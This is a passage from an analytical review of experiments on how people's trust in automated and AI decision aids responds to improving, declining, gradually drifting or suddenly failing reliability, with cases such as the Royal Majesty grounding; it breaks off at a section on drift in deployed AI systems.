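This second comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The 49 newcomers took part later, were about three years older on average, and fewer of them came from the student pool. Their aid also reached 100% reliability in the fourth block and stayed there, so they met 30 errors instead of 75, and none in the second half. The groups therefore differed in starting reliability, number of errors and time spent with a perfect aid. In the first block, the newcomers also trusted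 their 70% reliable aid less than the others had trusted their 50% reliable aid. If the ratings reflected reliability, the newcomers' trust should have been higher. Their lower initial trust also had more room to rise.

Holland and colleagues repeated the two full staircases with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Participants answered before and after seeing the recommendation, so the researchers could measure dependence. Average trust stayed flat in both groups, and their trends did not differ significantly (F = 0.47, p = .74). Dependence rose by about 0.02 per block with the improving aid and fell by about 0.03 per block with the declining one, or roughly 10 and 15 percentage points over the whole staircase. Neither slope was significant on its own (p = .15 and .05), but the two groups' trends differed significantly (F(3.15, 245.4)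 = 6.21, p < .001).

Only 80 of the 139 recruits entered this analysis. The researchers excluded everyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, judging that they were probably not engaged. This cutoff screens out guessing well, since someone who tossed a coin for all 300 images would pass only about 1% of the time. But a diligent person who could judge the colours correctly 55% of the time would fail about three times in four, even though they could gain a lot from a good aid. The results therefore describe people who were fairly good at the task without the aid.

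Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then showed 80 people the correct answer after every image, expecting trust to follow reliability once people could see the errors. Trust stayed flat again, but people who had begun with the good aid trusted it more throughout (F(1, 452) = 28.131, p < .001).

The second number in that bracket, 452, is the degrees of freedom for error, roughly the number of independent observations left after fitting the averages. With 80 people in two groups, it should be no more than 78. The reported value is close to 480, the number of block averages from 80 people over six blocks, so the analysis seems to have treated each block average as if it came from a different person.

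This would exaggerate the evidence for a difference between the groups, because six ratings from one person would count as ratings from six people. In the worst case, where each person's trust was identical in every block, the correct F value would be about 4.7 and the p value near .03, so the difference would still be significant, but only barely. The same mistake would make changes over time harder to detect, because the test would compare them with an estimate of random variation that includes stable differences between people. The finding that trust stayed flat in this experiment is therefore less certain than it looks.

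| | Rittenberg and colleagues | Holland and colleagues | Holland and Neyedli |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98, plus 49 starting at 70% | 80 of 139 recruited | 80 |
| Recommendation appeared | before the image | after a first answer | after the image |
| Correct answer shown | never | never | after every image |
| Trust, 50% to 100% | fell | flat | flat and lower |
| Trust, 100% to 50% | fell after a delay | flat | flat and higher |
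| Final accuracy | followed reliability | followed reliability | followed reliability |

### How far the experiments conflict

None of the three experiments found rising trust in people whose aid started at 50%. The results differ mainly in that trust generally declined in the first experiment but not in the other two. That decline occurred whether the aid improved or deteriorated, so the difference provides little evidence about whether people treat improvement and deterioration differently.

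Its cause is also hard to identify, because the researchers changed the source of participants, the rule for excluding them and when the recommendation appeared between the first and second experiments. Holland and colleagues suspect the timing of the recommendation, because people who have already committed to an answer may judge the advice against their own performance. Nobody has tested both timings in one experiment. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust in their experiment, but trust was just as flat in the 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback.

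Average trust can also stay flat while individuals' trust changes, for example if half the participants gain trust and the other half lose as much. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since it describes a decision tree that predicts with 70% accuracy which pattern a person's trust will follow.

All three experiments also made the steps in reliability easier to notice than real drift would be. Each new level came with a new block, and Rittenberg and colleagues warned people that the aid's accuracy could vary from one survey site to the next. If trust barely followed reliability under these conditions, it seems unlikely to follow it more closely when an aid drifts without these cues, at least in a task this difficult.

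In an older experiment, reported in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015), the aid's reliability either rose from 80% to 95% or fell from 95% to 80%, in steps of five percentage points. This range is closer to that of useful aids. How well people calibrated their trust had little to do with how well they performed the task or detected the aid's failures. But as Rittenberg and colleagues point out, the researchers did not report trust separately for the two orders, so the experiment does not show whether improvement and decline have different effects. The steps were also half the size of Dalhousie's, which made them harder to notice.

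### Following the aid without trusting it more

Holland and colleagues conclude from their results that dependence can change independently of trust. But to judge whether people adapted their behaviour to the aid, we first need to work out what would have happened if they hadn't adapted at all.

Final accuracy is poor evidence that participants adapted to changes in the aid's reliability. Suppose a participant judges 70% of the images correctly alone and switches on half of the occasions when the aid disagrees, whatever its reliability. This person's final answers are right 60% of the time with a 50% reliable aid and 85% of the time with a perfect one. Accuracy closely follows reliability even though the person's behavior doesn't change. The rise and fall in accuracy in all three experiments therefore shows only that people used the aid some of the time.

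Dependence is better evidence, but it can change even when nobody notices a change in the aid. When the aid is perfect, every disagreement means that the participant's first answer was wrong. When the aid is at 50%, a participant who is right 70% of the time has a wrong first answer in only 30% of disagreements. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and so more willing to change them. If they switched in 60% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong and 50% when it was right, dependence would rise from 53% with the 50% aid to 60% with the perfect one. This would account for 7 of the 10 to 15 points that Holland and colleagues observed. The researchers could check this by comparing how often people switched away from right and wrong first answers at each level of reliability.

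The ratings and the switching show a gap between trust and dependence. People's doubts about particular images may explain this gap, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they knew more than they reported on the slider.

People whose aid started at 70% reliability came to trust it more, but their accuracy fluctuated between 80% and 85% and never rose steadily. The aid was perfect for the last 150 images, so they could have got every one right by following it. Despite their growing trust, they still overruled it on a substantial share of those images.

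*The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a research summary from Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that trust beliefs and reliance change in different ways over time.

### Failures count for more than successes

If an aid's mistakes lower trust more than its correct answers raise it, an improving aid needs more than one correct answer to make up for each early mistake. Yang and colleagues measured both effects after each picture in their recognition task. When people's first answer was right and they kept it, their trust rose by 1.2 points out of 100 if the aid had agreed and fell by 3.7 if it had been wrong. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer because of a wrong recommendation, and rose by 1.9 when they corrected a wrong answer because of a right one. These changes did not differ significantly between aids that were 70%, 80% and 90%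 reliable.

The two step sizes imply a level of reliability at which trust stands still. If trust rises by u after a correct recommendation and falls by d after a wrong one, its average change per case at reliability r is

$$\Delta = r\,u - (1-r)\,d$$

This is zero when r equals d/(u + d). With steps of 1.2 and 3.7, the break-even reliability is about 76%, and the other matching pairs of steps give about 72%. Trust should gradually rise if an aid's reliability is above the break-even level and fall if it is below. The steps have to shrink near the ends of the scale, so the formula predicts the direction of the change in trust better than its size.

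On the Dalhousie staircase, a declining aid starts well above the break-even level and crosses it halfway, so trust should hold up for three blocks and then fall, much as it did in the first experiment. An improving aid rises through the same level, so trust should fall for three blocks and then recover. Instead, trust kept falling, even in the last block, when the aid had no failures. The greater weight given to failures than to successes therefore cannot by itself explain the continued fall.

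The lack of feedback might. Without it, the only sign of a mistake is that the aid disagrees with the user. Someone who judges a proportion a of the images correctly, independently of the aid, will agree with it in a proportion

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-r)$$

of cases. If a is 70%, agreement is 50% with the worst aid and only 70% with the perfect one. A user who puts every disagreement down to the aid would think that even the perfect aid failed three times in ten, and trust would drift downwards at every step of the staircase, in both directions.

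Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust followed reliability more closely in participants with more self-confidence, and the formula may also explain why. Over the whole staircase, the rate of agreement changes by 10 percentage points for someone who is right 60% of the time and by 40 for someone who is right 90% of the time. If the more confident participants really were more accurate, they had clearer evidence about the aid's reliability.

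But the explanation fails for the people who started at 70%, whose trust rose even though they had no feedback either. It also fails for Holland and Neyedli's participants, who saw the correct answer every time and so could tell that the aid had stopped making mistakes.

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) reports that trust fell faster than it rose over a longer stretch of work. Thirty-two people wearing mixed-reality headsets took batteries apart with a simulated robot that loosened the screws. Each battery contained more rusty screws than the last. In one run the robot loosened every screw, while in the other it failed on the rusty ones and caused an explosion on the fifth battery. Average trust rose from 5.2 to 6.0 out of 7 in the reliable run and fell from 5.9 to 2.7 in the unreliable one. Even excluding the explosion,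 trust fell about twice as fast as it rose in the reliable run.

Some of that difference comes from the scale, because trust that starts at 5.2 can rise by less than two points but fall by more than four. The comparison is also between a robot that got steadily worse and one that was good from the start, so it measures how fast people come to trust a machine that has always been reliable, not one that used to be unreliable.

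### Users who stop looking

People who have given up on an aid may never find out that it has improved. This is one explanation from Dalhousie University for the results of the first experiment. Participants given a faulty aid would quickly learn that their own judgement was better, check its recommendations less and less, and so not notice that it was improving.

In a press release from idw, a German science news service, Professor de Véricourt says that people override algorithms partly out of distrust, but perhaps also because they have too few opportunities to learn how to use them well. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* reports that, in the same research, people came to trust a machine more when they followed its recommendation and it proved correct.

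This could happen to the factory inspector. Suppose she thinks the program is poor and scraps a board that it marks as sound. Nobody tests scrapped boards, so she never discovers that the program was right. Even if the program became 99% reliable, she would go on scrapping good boards. If she had shipped the board, the absence of a complaint would at least have been slight evidence that the program was right.

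The explanation fits the laboratory results less well. The recommendation appeared on the screen for every image, so participants could not avoid it as an operator can avoid a machine by switching it off. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they cannot have stopped using it completely. In the third experiment, the correct answer appeared after every image, so even participants who ignored the aid's advice could see that it was improving.

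Yang and colleagues' results also support this. When people had been wrong on their own and the aid had been right, their trust rose by 1.9 points if they had followed it and by 1.6 if they had not, a difference that was not significant. People who see the outcome of every case seem to give an aid almost as much credit for good advice they ignored as for good advice they followed. Neglect is therefore a more likely explanation in workplaces where feedback depends on the user's decision than in these experiments.

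### A minimum useful level

Rittenberg and colleagues started their second experiment at 70% reliability because of a 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon. It found that an aid begins to help people's performance at about that level, and that using a less reliable one may do harm. If an aid starts below 70%, people might stop using it before it improves enough to help them.

In the first experiment, the improving aid reached the 70% threshold after 100 images and stayed at or above it for the remaining 200, but trust continued to fall. Crossing the threshold was therefore not enough to stop the decline. If the level matters, it must matter most at the beginning. The group that started at 70% fits that idea, but it differed in so many other ways that the experiment cannot show that 70% was the reason. Finding out whether there is a boundary, and where it lies, would require comparing an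 aid that starts at 60% with one that starts at 80% and otherwise follows a similar path.

There is no strong reason to expect the same boundary for everyone, since people who do well alone have less to gain from an aid. Wickens and Dixon's threshold is also a threshold for performance, and trust might respond to something else. Yang and colleagues' step sizes imply a break-even level of 72 to 76%. This is suggestively close to 70%, but it comes from one memory task in which people knew after each picture whether they had been right.

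Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using automation only when it is reasonably reliable, at around 70%, though they note that the figure may vary with the application. This is still sensible advice for someone introducing a new system.

### An early verdict that persists

People may also form an opinion of an aid early and keep it. Holland and Neyedli's result seems to fit this pattern. The group that began with the good aid trusted its aid more than the other group did throughout all 300 images, even though by the end its aid was at chance level and the other group's was perfect.

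Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested first impressions more directly. They showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated image classifier; 19 labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. Half of the participants had little or no knowledge of entomology, while the rest had taken at least a year of university courses in it. After exclusions, 111 people remained.

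Knowledgeable participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly when the classifier became perfect. Afterwards, 21 of the 28 people in the first group described a loss of trust, while only 8 of the 27 in the second described a gain. Eleven of those 27 said they had distrusted the system throughout. One of them had noticed that it "got much better towards the end", but by then considered its earlier mistakes too scandalous to overlook.

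That comment shows a difference between belief and attitude. The participant had noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system, so neither poor perception nor neglect can explain the distrust.

The best evidence that early experience counted for too much comes from participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy at the end of the session. By then both groups had seen the same 40 labels, so their estimates should have been similar, but among the knowledgeable participants the order of the labels made a clear difference (p < .001). Higher average trust in the group that saw the correct labels first would be weaker evidence, because even someone who kept a fair running tally would think better of the classifier for most of the session if its successes came first.

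Order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier and overestimated it in either case. They could not recognise most of its errors, so they did not form a bad first impression. The Dalhousie experiments fit this explanation well. Early reliability had a lasting effect on trust in the experiment with feedback, where people could see every error. In the two without feedback, overall trust did not differ significantly between people who started with the good aid and those who started with the bad one (p = .14 and .82). The three experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation, but it would be easy to test by giving feedback to half the participants in a single experiment.

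An early judgment cannot fully explain the first experiment, though. Someone who forms a low opinion and keeps it should show low, steady trust, but Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust declined over 300 images. A long memory for errors would not produce a decline either. If people averaged everything they had seen, their estimate of the improving aid would be 50% after the first block and rise five points per block to 75%. Trust could fall only if they started with higher expectations than the aid could meet, or if something else, such as boredom or their own disagreement with the aid, lowered it.

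Alhaji and colleagues' robot experiment gives a reason to doubt that first impressions last. Half of the participants worked with the unreliable robot first. At the start of the reliable run, they rated their trust at 4.8, compared with 5.6 for those who met the reliable robot first. By the fifth battery, most of the gap had closed, with ratings of 5.9 and 6.1. Neither difference was significant, though with 16 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The break between the runs may have helped close the gap by giving people a natural point to start afresh. The Eindhoven summary also describes the overreliance and underreliance that follow from early experiences as temporary.

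People's prior expectations may also matter. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more to both increases and decreases in its reliability. This difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors, and the results favoured attributing errors to something outside the aid. A user who does so can think that the aid's performance depends on conditions, and so has a reason to reassess it when conditions change. Rittenberg and colleagues told all their participants that soil and environment caused the errors, but trust in the improving aid still fell. Such an explanation may be of little use to people who cannot tell when the aid is right.

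### Improvement that people are shown

Users of the Dalhousie aid had to work out for themselves that it was improving. People respond more favourably when somebody shows them that a system can learn. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) compared how far people relied on human and algorithmic advisers in a task with objectively correct answers. Reliance on the two differed only after people had become familiar with an adviser and seen it err. Demonstrating that the adviser could learn offset the effect of familiarity.

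The result is evidence against the idea that people distrust an algorithm for its early mistakes regardless of how it performs later. People seem to interpret a mistake differently when they can see the algorithm improving. They may see the mistake as a stage in training, but see the same mistake as a fixed defect when the algorithm has no visible history.

*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska et al., 2025) reports a series of experiments in which 905 people evaluated humans and AI systems whose work was either consistently good or improved over time. Participants preferred humans, but the preference was significantly smaller when both the human and the AI had improved. This held for tattoo design as well as for law, logistics and sales.

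The researchers laid out each performer's progress for these participants, so they did not have to detect a trend from scattered errors. A preference between a human and an AI also does not show whether trust matches reliability. A smaller preference for humans could mean that people judged the improving AI correctly, or that they expected more progress than it would go on to make. An inspector who learns that her program is "always learning" might likewise rely on it because of improvements it has not yet made.

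## Whether slow drift misleads people for longer than a sharp failure

The claim that the clouding lens would mislead the inspector for longer than the new lamps can be true or false depending on how it is stated, so it has to be made precise. It seems obvious because mistakes suddenly become three times as common after the lamps go in, while the lens never makes one morning much worse than the one before.

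In a fair comparison, the sudden and gradual losses start at the same reliability, end at the same reliability and come without warning. The count of cases begins when reliability begins to fall. If r̂ₜ is the user's perceived reliability after case t, rₜ is the aid's actual reliability, and δ is the largest overestimate that does no harm, the time for which a change misleads the user is

$$M = \text{number of cases } t \text{ in which } \hat r_t - r_t > \delta$$

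The claim is that M is larger for drift than for a step. Starting the count only when the change was complete would understate how long drift misled the inspector, because she would already have had 200 boards in which to adjust. The tolerance δ matters just as much. In the earlier calculation with a learning rate of 0.03, drift misled her for longer than the step when δ was 2 points, but not when it was 5.

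Trust ratings are not percentages, so they can't be compared directly with an aid's reliability. A researcher could instead compare them with ratings from a group who have only ever used a 70% reliable aid. By this standard, trust is too high for as long as it stays above that group's ratings.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only whether the reliability of an automated or AI aid changes gradually or suddenly. The ship, scratch-inspection and chess experiments used sudden changes. Rittenberg and colleagues changed reliability in steps, but compared rising with falling reliability. Comparing their results with the chess results would not isolate the effect of gradual change, because the tasks, the feedback and the size of the loss also differ.

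Liu's stress test could be used to compare gradual and sudden changes, because each score applies to a specified change in reliability and a specified observation period. However, the only lasting change in the data Liu reanalysed is the chess AI's sudden drop in reliability.

A new experiment would have to correct for the 20 extra mistakes that the overnight fall produces over 200 boards. Delaying the sudden fall until after board 100 would do this, because 100 boards at 90% reliability and 100 at 70% give 40 mistakes, the same as the steady slide. Both groups would then have the same starting reliability, final reliability and total number of mistakes, though the sudden-fall group would have seen more of its mistakes recently.

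The effect might be small. With a learning rate of 0.01, the delta rule predicts that at board 200 people would overestimate the program by about 7.3 points after the delayed step and 8.6 points after the drift. Single answers in the ship experiments scattered by about 11 points, so a study with one answer per person would need more than a thousand people per group to have a good chance of detecting this 1.3-point difference. It would need fewer if each person gave several answers, or if people tended to overlook drift in a way the delta rule leaves out, which would make the difference larger.

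### Steps and ramps on a display

Engineers have compared sudden and gradual changes, but in failing instruments rather than unreliable advisers. In *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, Gai (1975) had two graduate students watch a bar that wandered at random above and below a fixed line. Once in every trial, the bar's average position shifted up or down, and the student pressed one of two buttons as soon as they saw which way it had gone. In one session, the shift finished within a second and then held. In another, it kept growing at a steady rate until the student answered.

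The table gives the average detection times for the two students. Step sizes are in standard deviations (SD) of the bar's normal movement, and ramp speeds are in SD per second.

| Size of step | Time to detect step | Speed of ramp | Time to detect ramp |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5 SD | 20.9 s and 17.0 s | 1/12 SD per second | 12.3 s and 13.2 s |
| 1 SD | 11.5 s and 7.5 s | 1/6 SD per second | 9.2 s and 9.9 s |
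| 2 SD | 5.2 s and 4.2 s | 1/3 SD per second | 6.8 s and 7.1 s |
| 3 SD | 4.2 s and 3.1 s | 1/2 SD per second | 5.3 s and 5.7 s |

Both students noticed the slowest ramp sooner than the smallest step, and both noticed the two largest steps sooner than the two fastest ramps. This happened because each ramp took six seconds to reach the size of the step in the same row, then kept growing. By the time the students noticed the slowest ramp, it was about twice as large as the smallest step, so the detection times do not correspond to equal total losses.

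Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, proposed a model that allows a fairer comparison between sudden failures (steps) and gradual ones (ramps). In the model, the observer continually predicts what the display should show, adds up the differences between the prediction and the display, and reports a failure when the total is large enough. If this is right, the size of a step multiplied by the time taken to detect it should be constant. For a ramp, the corresponding constant is half its rate of change multiplied by the square of the detection time.

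Gai's data fit both predictions, since neither figure varied reliably across the four levels. The totals can therefore be used to compare ramps with steps. One student needed the same total for both (0.50 on Gai's scale), and the other needed a third less for ramps (0.44 instead of 0.67). So neither student was especially poor at noticing gradual change. They took longer to notice a fast ramp than a large step because the ramp was a smaller change at first. However, there were only two students, and the ramps came in the last session, when both had had more practice.

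The model also predicts what happens when a ramp levels off at the same size as a step, which Gai did not test. Suppose the loss takes D cases to reach its final size C, and a person notices once the total reaches K. Then

$$\text{lag after a step} = \frac{K}{C}, \qquad \text{lag after a ramp} = \frac{K}{C} + \frac{D}{2}$$

as long as the ramp is over before the person notices it. Spreading out a loss delays its discovery by half the time over which it is spread. If the person notices sooner, while the loss is still growing, the delay is less than that.

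For the inspector, the total could be the number of mistakes beyond those she expects. Suppose she sees every outcome and notices a change after six extra mistakes. The table ignores chance variation and shows how the speed of a fall in reliability from 90% to 70% would affect her.

| Time the fall takes | Boards until six extra mistakes | Reliability by then |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overnight | 30 | 70% |
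| 10 boards | 35 | 70% |
| 60 boards | 60 | 70% |
| 200 boards | 110 | 79% |
| 1,000 boards | 245 | 85% |

Under this rule, a gradual loss of reliability always misleads her for longer than a sudden one. But each change has caused the same six extra mistakes by the time she notices it.

Gai also tested the model on a more realistic task, described in Gai and Curry's *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing* (1977). During automatic landings in a Boeing 707 simulator, two observers watched for faults in the airspeed indicator and the glide-slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its proper descent path. One observer had been an Air Force pilot, and the other had spent many hours in the simulator but had no practical flying experience. In the first set of landings, faults reached full size almost at once. In the second, they built up with a time constant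 of 20 seconds, reaching 63% of their final size in that time.

Observers took 6 to 25 seconds on average to detect airspeed faults in the first set and 20 to 62 seconds in the second, depending on the observer and the size of the fault. For a fault that builds up in this way, the adding-up rule predicts an extra delay of at most 20 seconds. The actual extra delay was close to that, averaging 24 seconds over the seven available comparisons, but it ranged from 14 to 42 seconds. There is no detection time for one observer's smallest slow fault.

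The two sets differed in more than the speed of onset. In the second, Gai also made the normal disturbances to the aircraft ten times slower, which may have made a slow fault harder to tell from ordinary wandering. The observers were volunteers in the first set but were paid $4 an hour in the second because their enthusiasm had faded. Such differences could matter, as the glide-slope results show. One observer found these faults slightly sooner in the second set, even though they were half as large and slower to appear.

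The principle most likely to apply to unreliable aids is that a gradual loss provides less evidence at the start than a sudden one. The detection times do not carry over, because Gai's students knew that every trial contained exactly one change, and the landing observers met a fault in nine landings out of ten. Both groups also watched a continuous reading, whereas the inspector sees answers that are right or wrong and often doesn't learn which. Participants did not rate their trust, and each trial ended when the observer pressed the button, so the experiments cannot show how long someone would keep following a machine after noticing that it had got worse.

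### People who approve inflated estimates

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to show that people accept a gradual decline that they would reject if it were sudden. The failing source in its experiments was another person rather than a machine, but the gradual and sudden declines ended at the same level, unlike in Gai's study.

In the first of the four studies, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies. For each photograph, they approved or rejected somebody's estimate of the amount, and approving meant signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, participants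 who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and those who had seen the sudden jump approved 24%.

Bazerman has since written that he has lost faith in this paper's claims. His statement, dated February 2025, appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data for their joint papers came from. He took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. The 52% and 24% should therefore not count as evidence that people overlook gradual decline.

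The design's payment scheme has a problem that a new experiment on AI aids should avoid. Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they approved, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate. They also faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off, so the average penalty for approving such an estimate was 50 cents. Someone who knew that the $14 estimate was inflated would not have lost money on average by approving it, so approval did not necessarily mean that they were deceived.

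The second study came closer to measuring belief. After 12 rounds of approving or rejecting, 74 people estimated the contents of the jar themselves and earned money only if they were within 10% of the truth. Estimates averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. But the gradual group had seen inflated figures for nine rounds before the abrupt group saw any. The difference, if real, could have come from longer exposure to high numbers rather than from failing to notice a gradual rise.

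There is also some evidence against the wider idea that people gradually come to accept bad conduct. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. Those experiments tested people's own behaviour rather than how they monitor someone else's, so they provide little evidence either way about automated aids.

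### How a gradual loss can stay hidden

Even without a direct experiment, one reason to expect drift to be harder to notice than the adding-up rule implies is that people may judge an aid against its recent performance. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, describe how this could happen to someone monitoring a machine, who compares its behaviour with a mental model of how it normally behaves. If enough time passes after a change, the mental model begins to include the new behaviour, and the difference between what the machine is doing and what the person considers normal shrinks.

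Suppose the inspector compares the last 50 boards with the 50 before them. While the lens clouds, the later batch is always 5 points worse, which means two or three extra mistakes. Chance alone makes the difference between two such batches vary by about four mistakes, so she is unlikely to notice the decline, and the comparison does not get easier as the program gets worse. After the overnight fall, the difference grows to about ten extra mistakes at board 50, which she might well notice. It then shrinks and disappears by board 100, when both batches come from the 70% program.

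A moving standard therefore makes drift hard to see at every stage, while a step is easy to see at first and later impossible to see. If the inspector is busy during those first hundred boards, the step could mislead her for as long as the drift does. Wickens and Kessel's experiment does not show how quickly standards move. Its five participants either controlled a simulated system by hand or watched an autopilot control it, and every change in the system was sudden.

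People may also check an aid less once it seems dependable, and so see fewer of its mistakes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions but missed some. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

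The result came from comparing constant reliability with changing reliability. That makes it more relevant to drift than the common interpretation, that good automation makes people careless, would suggest. The alternating routine's reliability changed suddenly every ten minutes, which may have kept people watching. A slow decline would probably feel much more like constant reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues did not test one, and they measured whether people caught individual misses, not whether they noticed that misses had become more common. The effect also depended on workload, since people detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task.

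Less checking can make a declining program look better. Suppose the inspector checks every board when the program is new and 90% reliable, and finds ten mistakes per hundred. She is satisfied and cuts back to checking one board in five. The lens then clouds until reliability is 80%. She now finds about four mistakes for every hundred boards the program processes, instead of ten, although the program makes twice as many as before. She will see the decline only if she divides the mistakes she finds by the number of boards she checks.

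Reduced checking also lengthens the lag after a sudden change, but the change itself can prompt people to resume some of their checking. The drivers in the motorway simulator looked at the road more as soon as the car began to swerve. Drift provides no such prompt, so the inspector could still be cutting back her checks while the program becomes less reliable.

Automation can also hide a problem by correcting for it, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A controller that corrects each small disturbance keeps the readings normal, so a trend may not become visible until the controller can no longer hold it back. Wickens and Kessel similarly argue that when a controller adapts fully to a change in the system, the error on the display looks the same as before, and the change appears only in how the controller is working. An operator with a hand on the stick may feel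 that difference, but someone watching an autopilot sees only the display.

In the factory, the camera's software might brighten each photograph to make up for the clouding lens. If the lens loses 0.1% of its light per board and the software can make up for a loss of up to 30%, the program stays 90% reliable for 300 boards and then begins to fail. The inspector's estimate of its reliability is correct until then, but she can't tell from the program's answers that it is about to get worse. This masking is not strictly an instance of the claim, because it misleads people only about future reliability. The lens deteriorates slowly, but reliability could fall quite suddenly if the software reaches its limit all at once.

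### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, a sudden fault had a gradual effect. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its bridge system could steer it along a planned route using GPS positions. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

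The problem appears to have started with a loose wire in the GPS antenna, The Royal Gazette reported in *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*. The connection failed soon after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which calculated the ship's position from its heading and speed since the last known point but did not account for wind and current. These slowly carried the ship off its planned route. The autopilot kept using the calculated positions as if they came from satellites, and the officers did not realise what had happened for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground.

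The loss of the satellite signal was sudden, and somebody could have noticed it within minutes, since the receiver gave a brief alarm and showed the change of mode in small letters on its display. The position error grew gradually from zero, by an average of half a mile per hour. If it grew steadily, it was only about 2 miles after four hours and 6 miles after twelve. An error of that size had no visible consequences in the open sea.

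Suppose a position counts as correct when it is within 2 miles of the truth. If the error grew steadily, every reading in the first four hours was correct and every reading in the next thirty was wrong, so reliability fell abruptly from 100% to zero. Whether the officers faced a step or a drift therefore depends on whether the change in question is in the antenna, the size of the error or the proportion of correct positions.

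The grounding shows that a growing error can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that a sudden error would have been noticed sooner. An officer might have noticed a 17-mile jump between one plotted position and the next, but might have missed a constant 17-mile error that was there when the ship left harbour, because there would still have been few landmarks to check against at sea. The ship also carried an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, and comparing its positions with the receiver's would have exposed either kind of error.

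The Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) gives the probable cause as the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system and the cruise line's failure to train them adequately in it. This fits the idea that people check a dependable aid less. But it is a single accident that investigators studied because it ended badly, and nobody keeps a comparable record of position errors that officers caught after an hour.

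### When drift does not mislead for longer

If users see outcomes often and learn from them quickly enough to keep their overestimate of reliability too small to matter, slow drift does not mislead them for longer than a sudden fall. After a sudden fall, all users badly overestimate reliability for at least a few cases.

Slow drift still misleads people for longer when feedback is very rare, but the relative difference is smaller. If every board is tested, an inspector who waits for six extra mistakes needs about 30 boards after the overnight fall and 110 when the fall takes 200 boards, which is more than three times as many. If only one board in ten is tested, the inspector needs about 300 and 400, a difference of a third. A factory that hardly ever tests its boards therefore has a serious problem, because its inspectors will be slow to notice either kind of change.

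A fast drift is practically the same as a sudden drop. Under the adding-up rule, spreading a loss over ten boards adds about five boards to the lag, and differences in how readily people report a change would be large enough to hide that.

How long people are misled also depends on the size of the loss. In the scratch-inspection experiment, nearly half the participants failed to report a sudden 5-point loss from 90% within 100 trials, though they were looking for it. If an inspector never notices a loss that small, she overestimates the program for as long as she uses it, whether the loss was sudden or gradual. A small step can even go unnoticed for longer than a drift that keeps going, because the drift eventually becomes large enough to notice, which is why Gai's students found the slowest ramp sooner than the smallest step.

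Noticing a failure may not stop people from overtrusting the aid. Most of the chess players were still performing far below their earlier level on the last five problems, well after their AI's performance had collapsed. If people keep following an aid because they doubt themselves or have no time to do the work alone, an obvious failure could keep them following bad advice for about as long as a subtle one.

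Drift is most likely to mislead people for longer than a sudden failure when it unfolds over many more cases than they would need to notice the same loss if it happened all at once, and when they have other work to do and no fixed record to check the aid against. Even then, a longer period of misplaced trust does not necessarily do more harm. The *Royal Majesty*'s error did no harm for most of the 34 hours it lasted, while an equally large error that began near the shoal could have grounded the ship in minutes.

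## Drift and updates in deployed AI systems

The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* remained the same machine throughout the voyage. People who use an AI model over the internet can't count on this, because the provider runs the model on its own computers and can replace or adjust it at any time. Reliability also varies by task. A chatbot might be right 98% of the time when it summarises letters and 70% of the time when it checks contracts. Its users then have to keep track of its reliability on each task, and a change may affect only one of them.

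### Three causes of change

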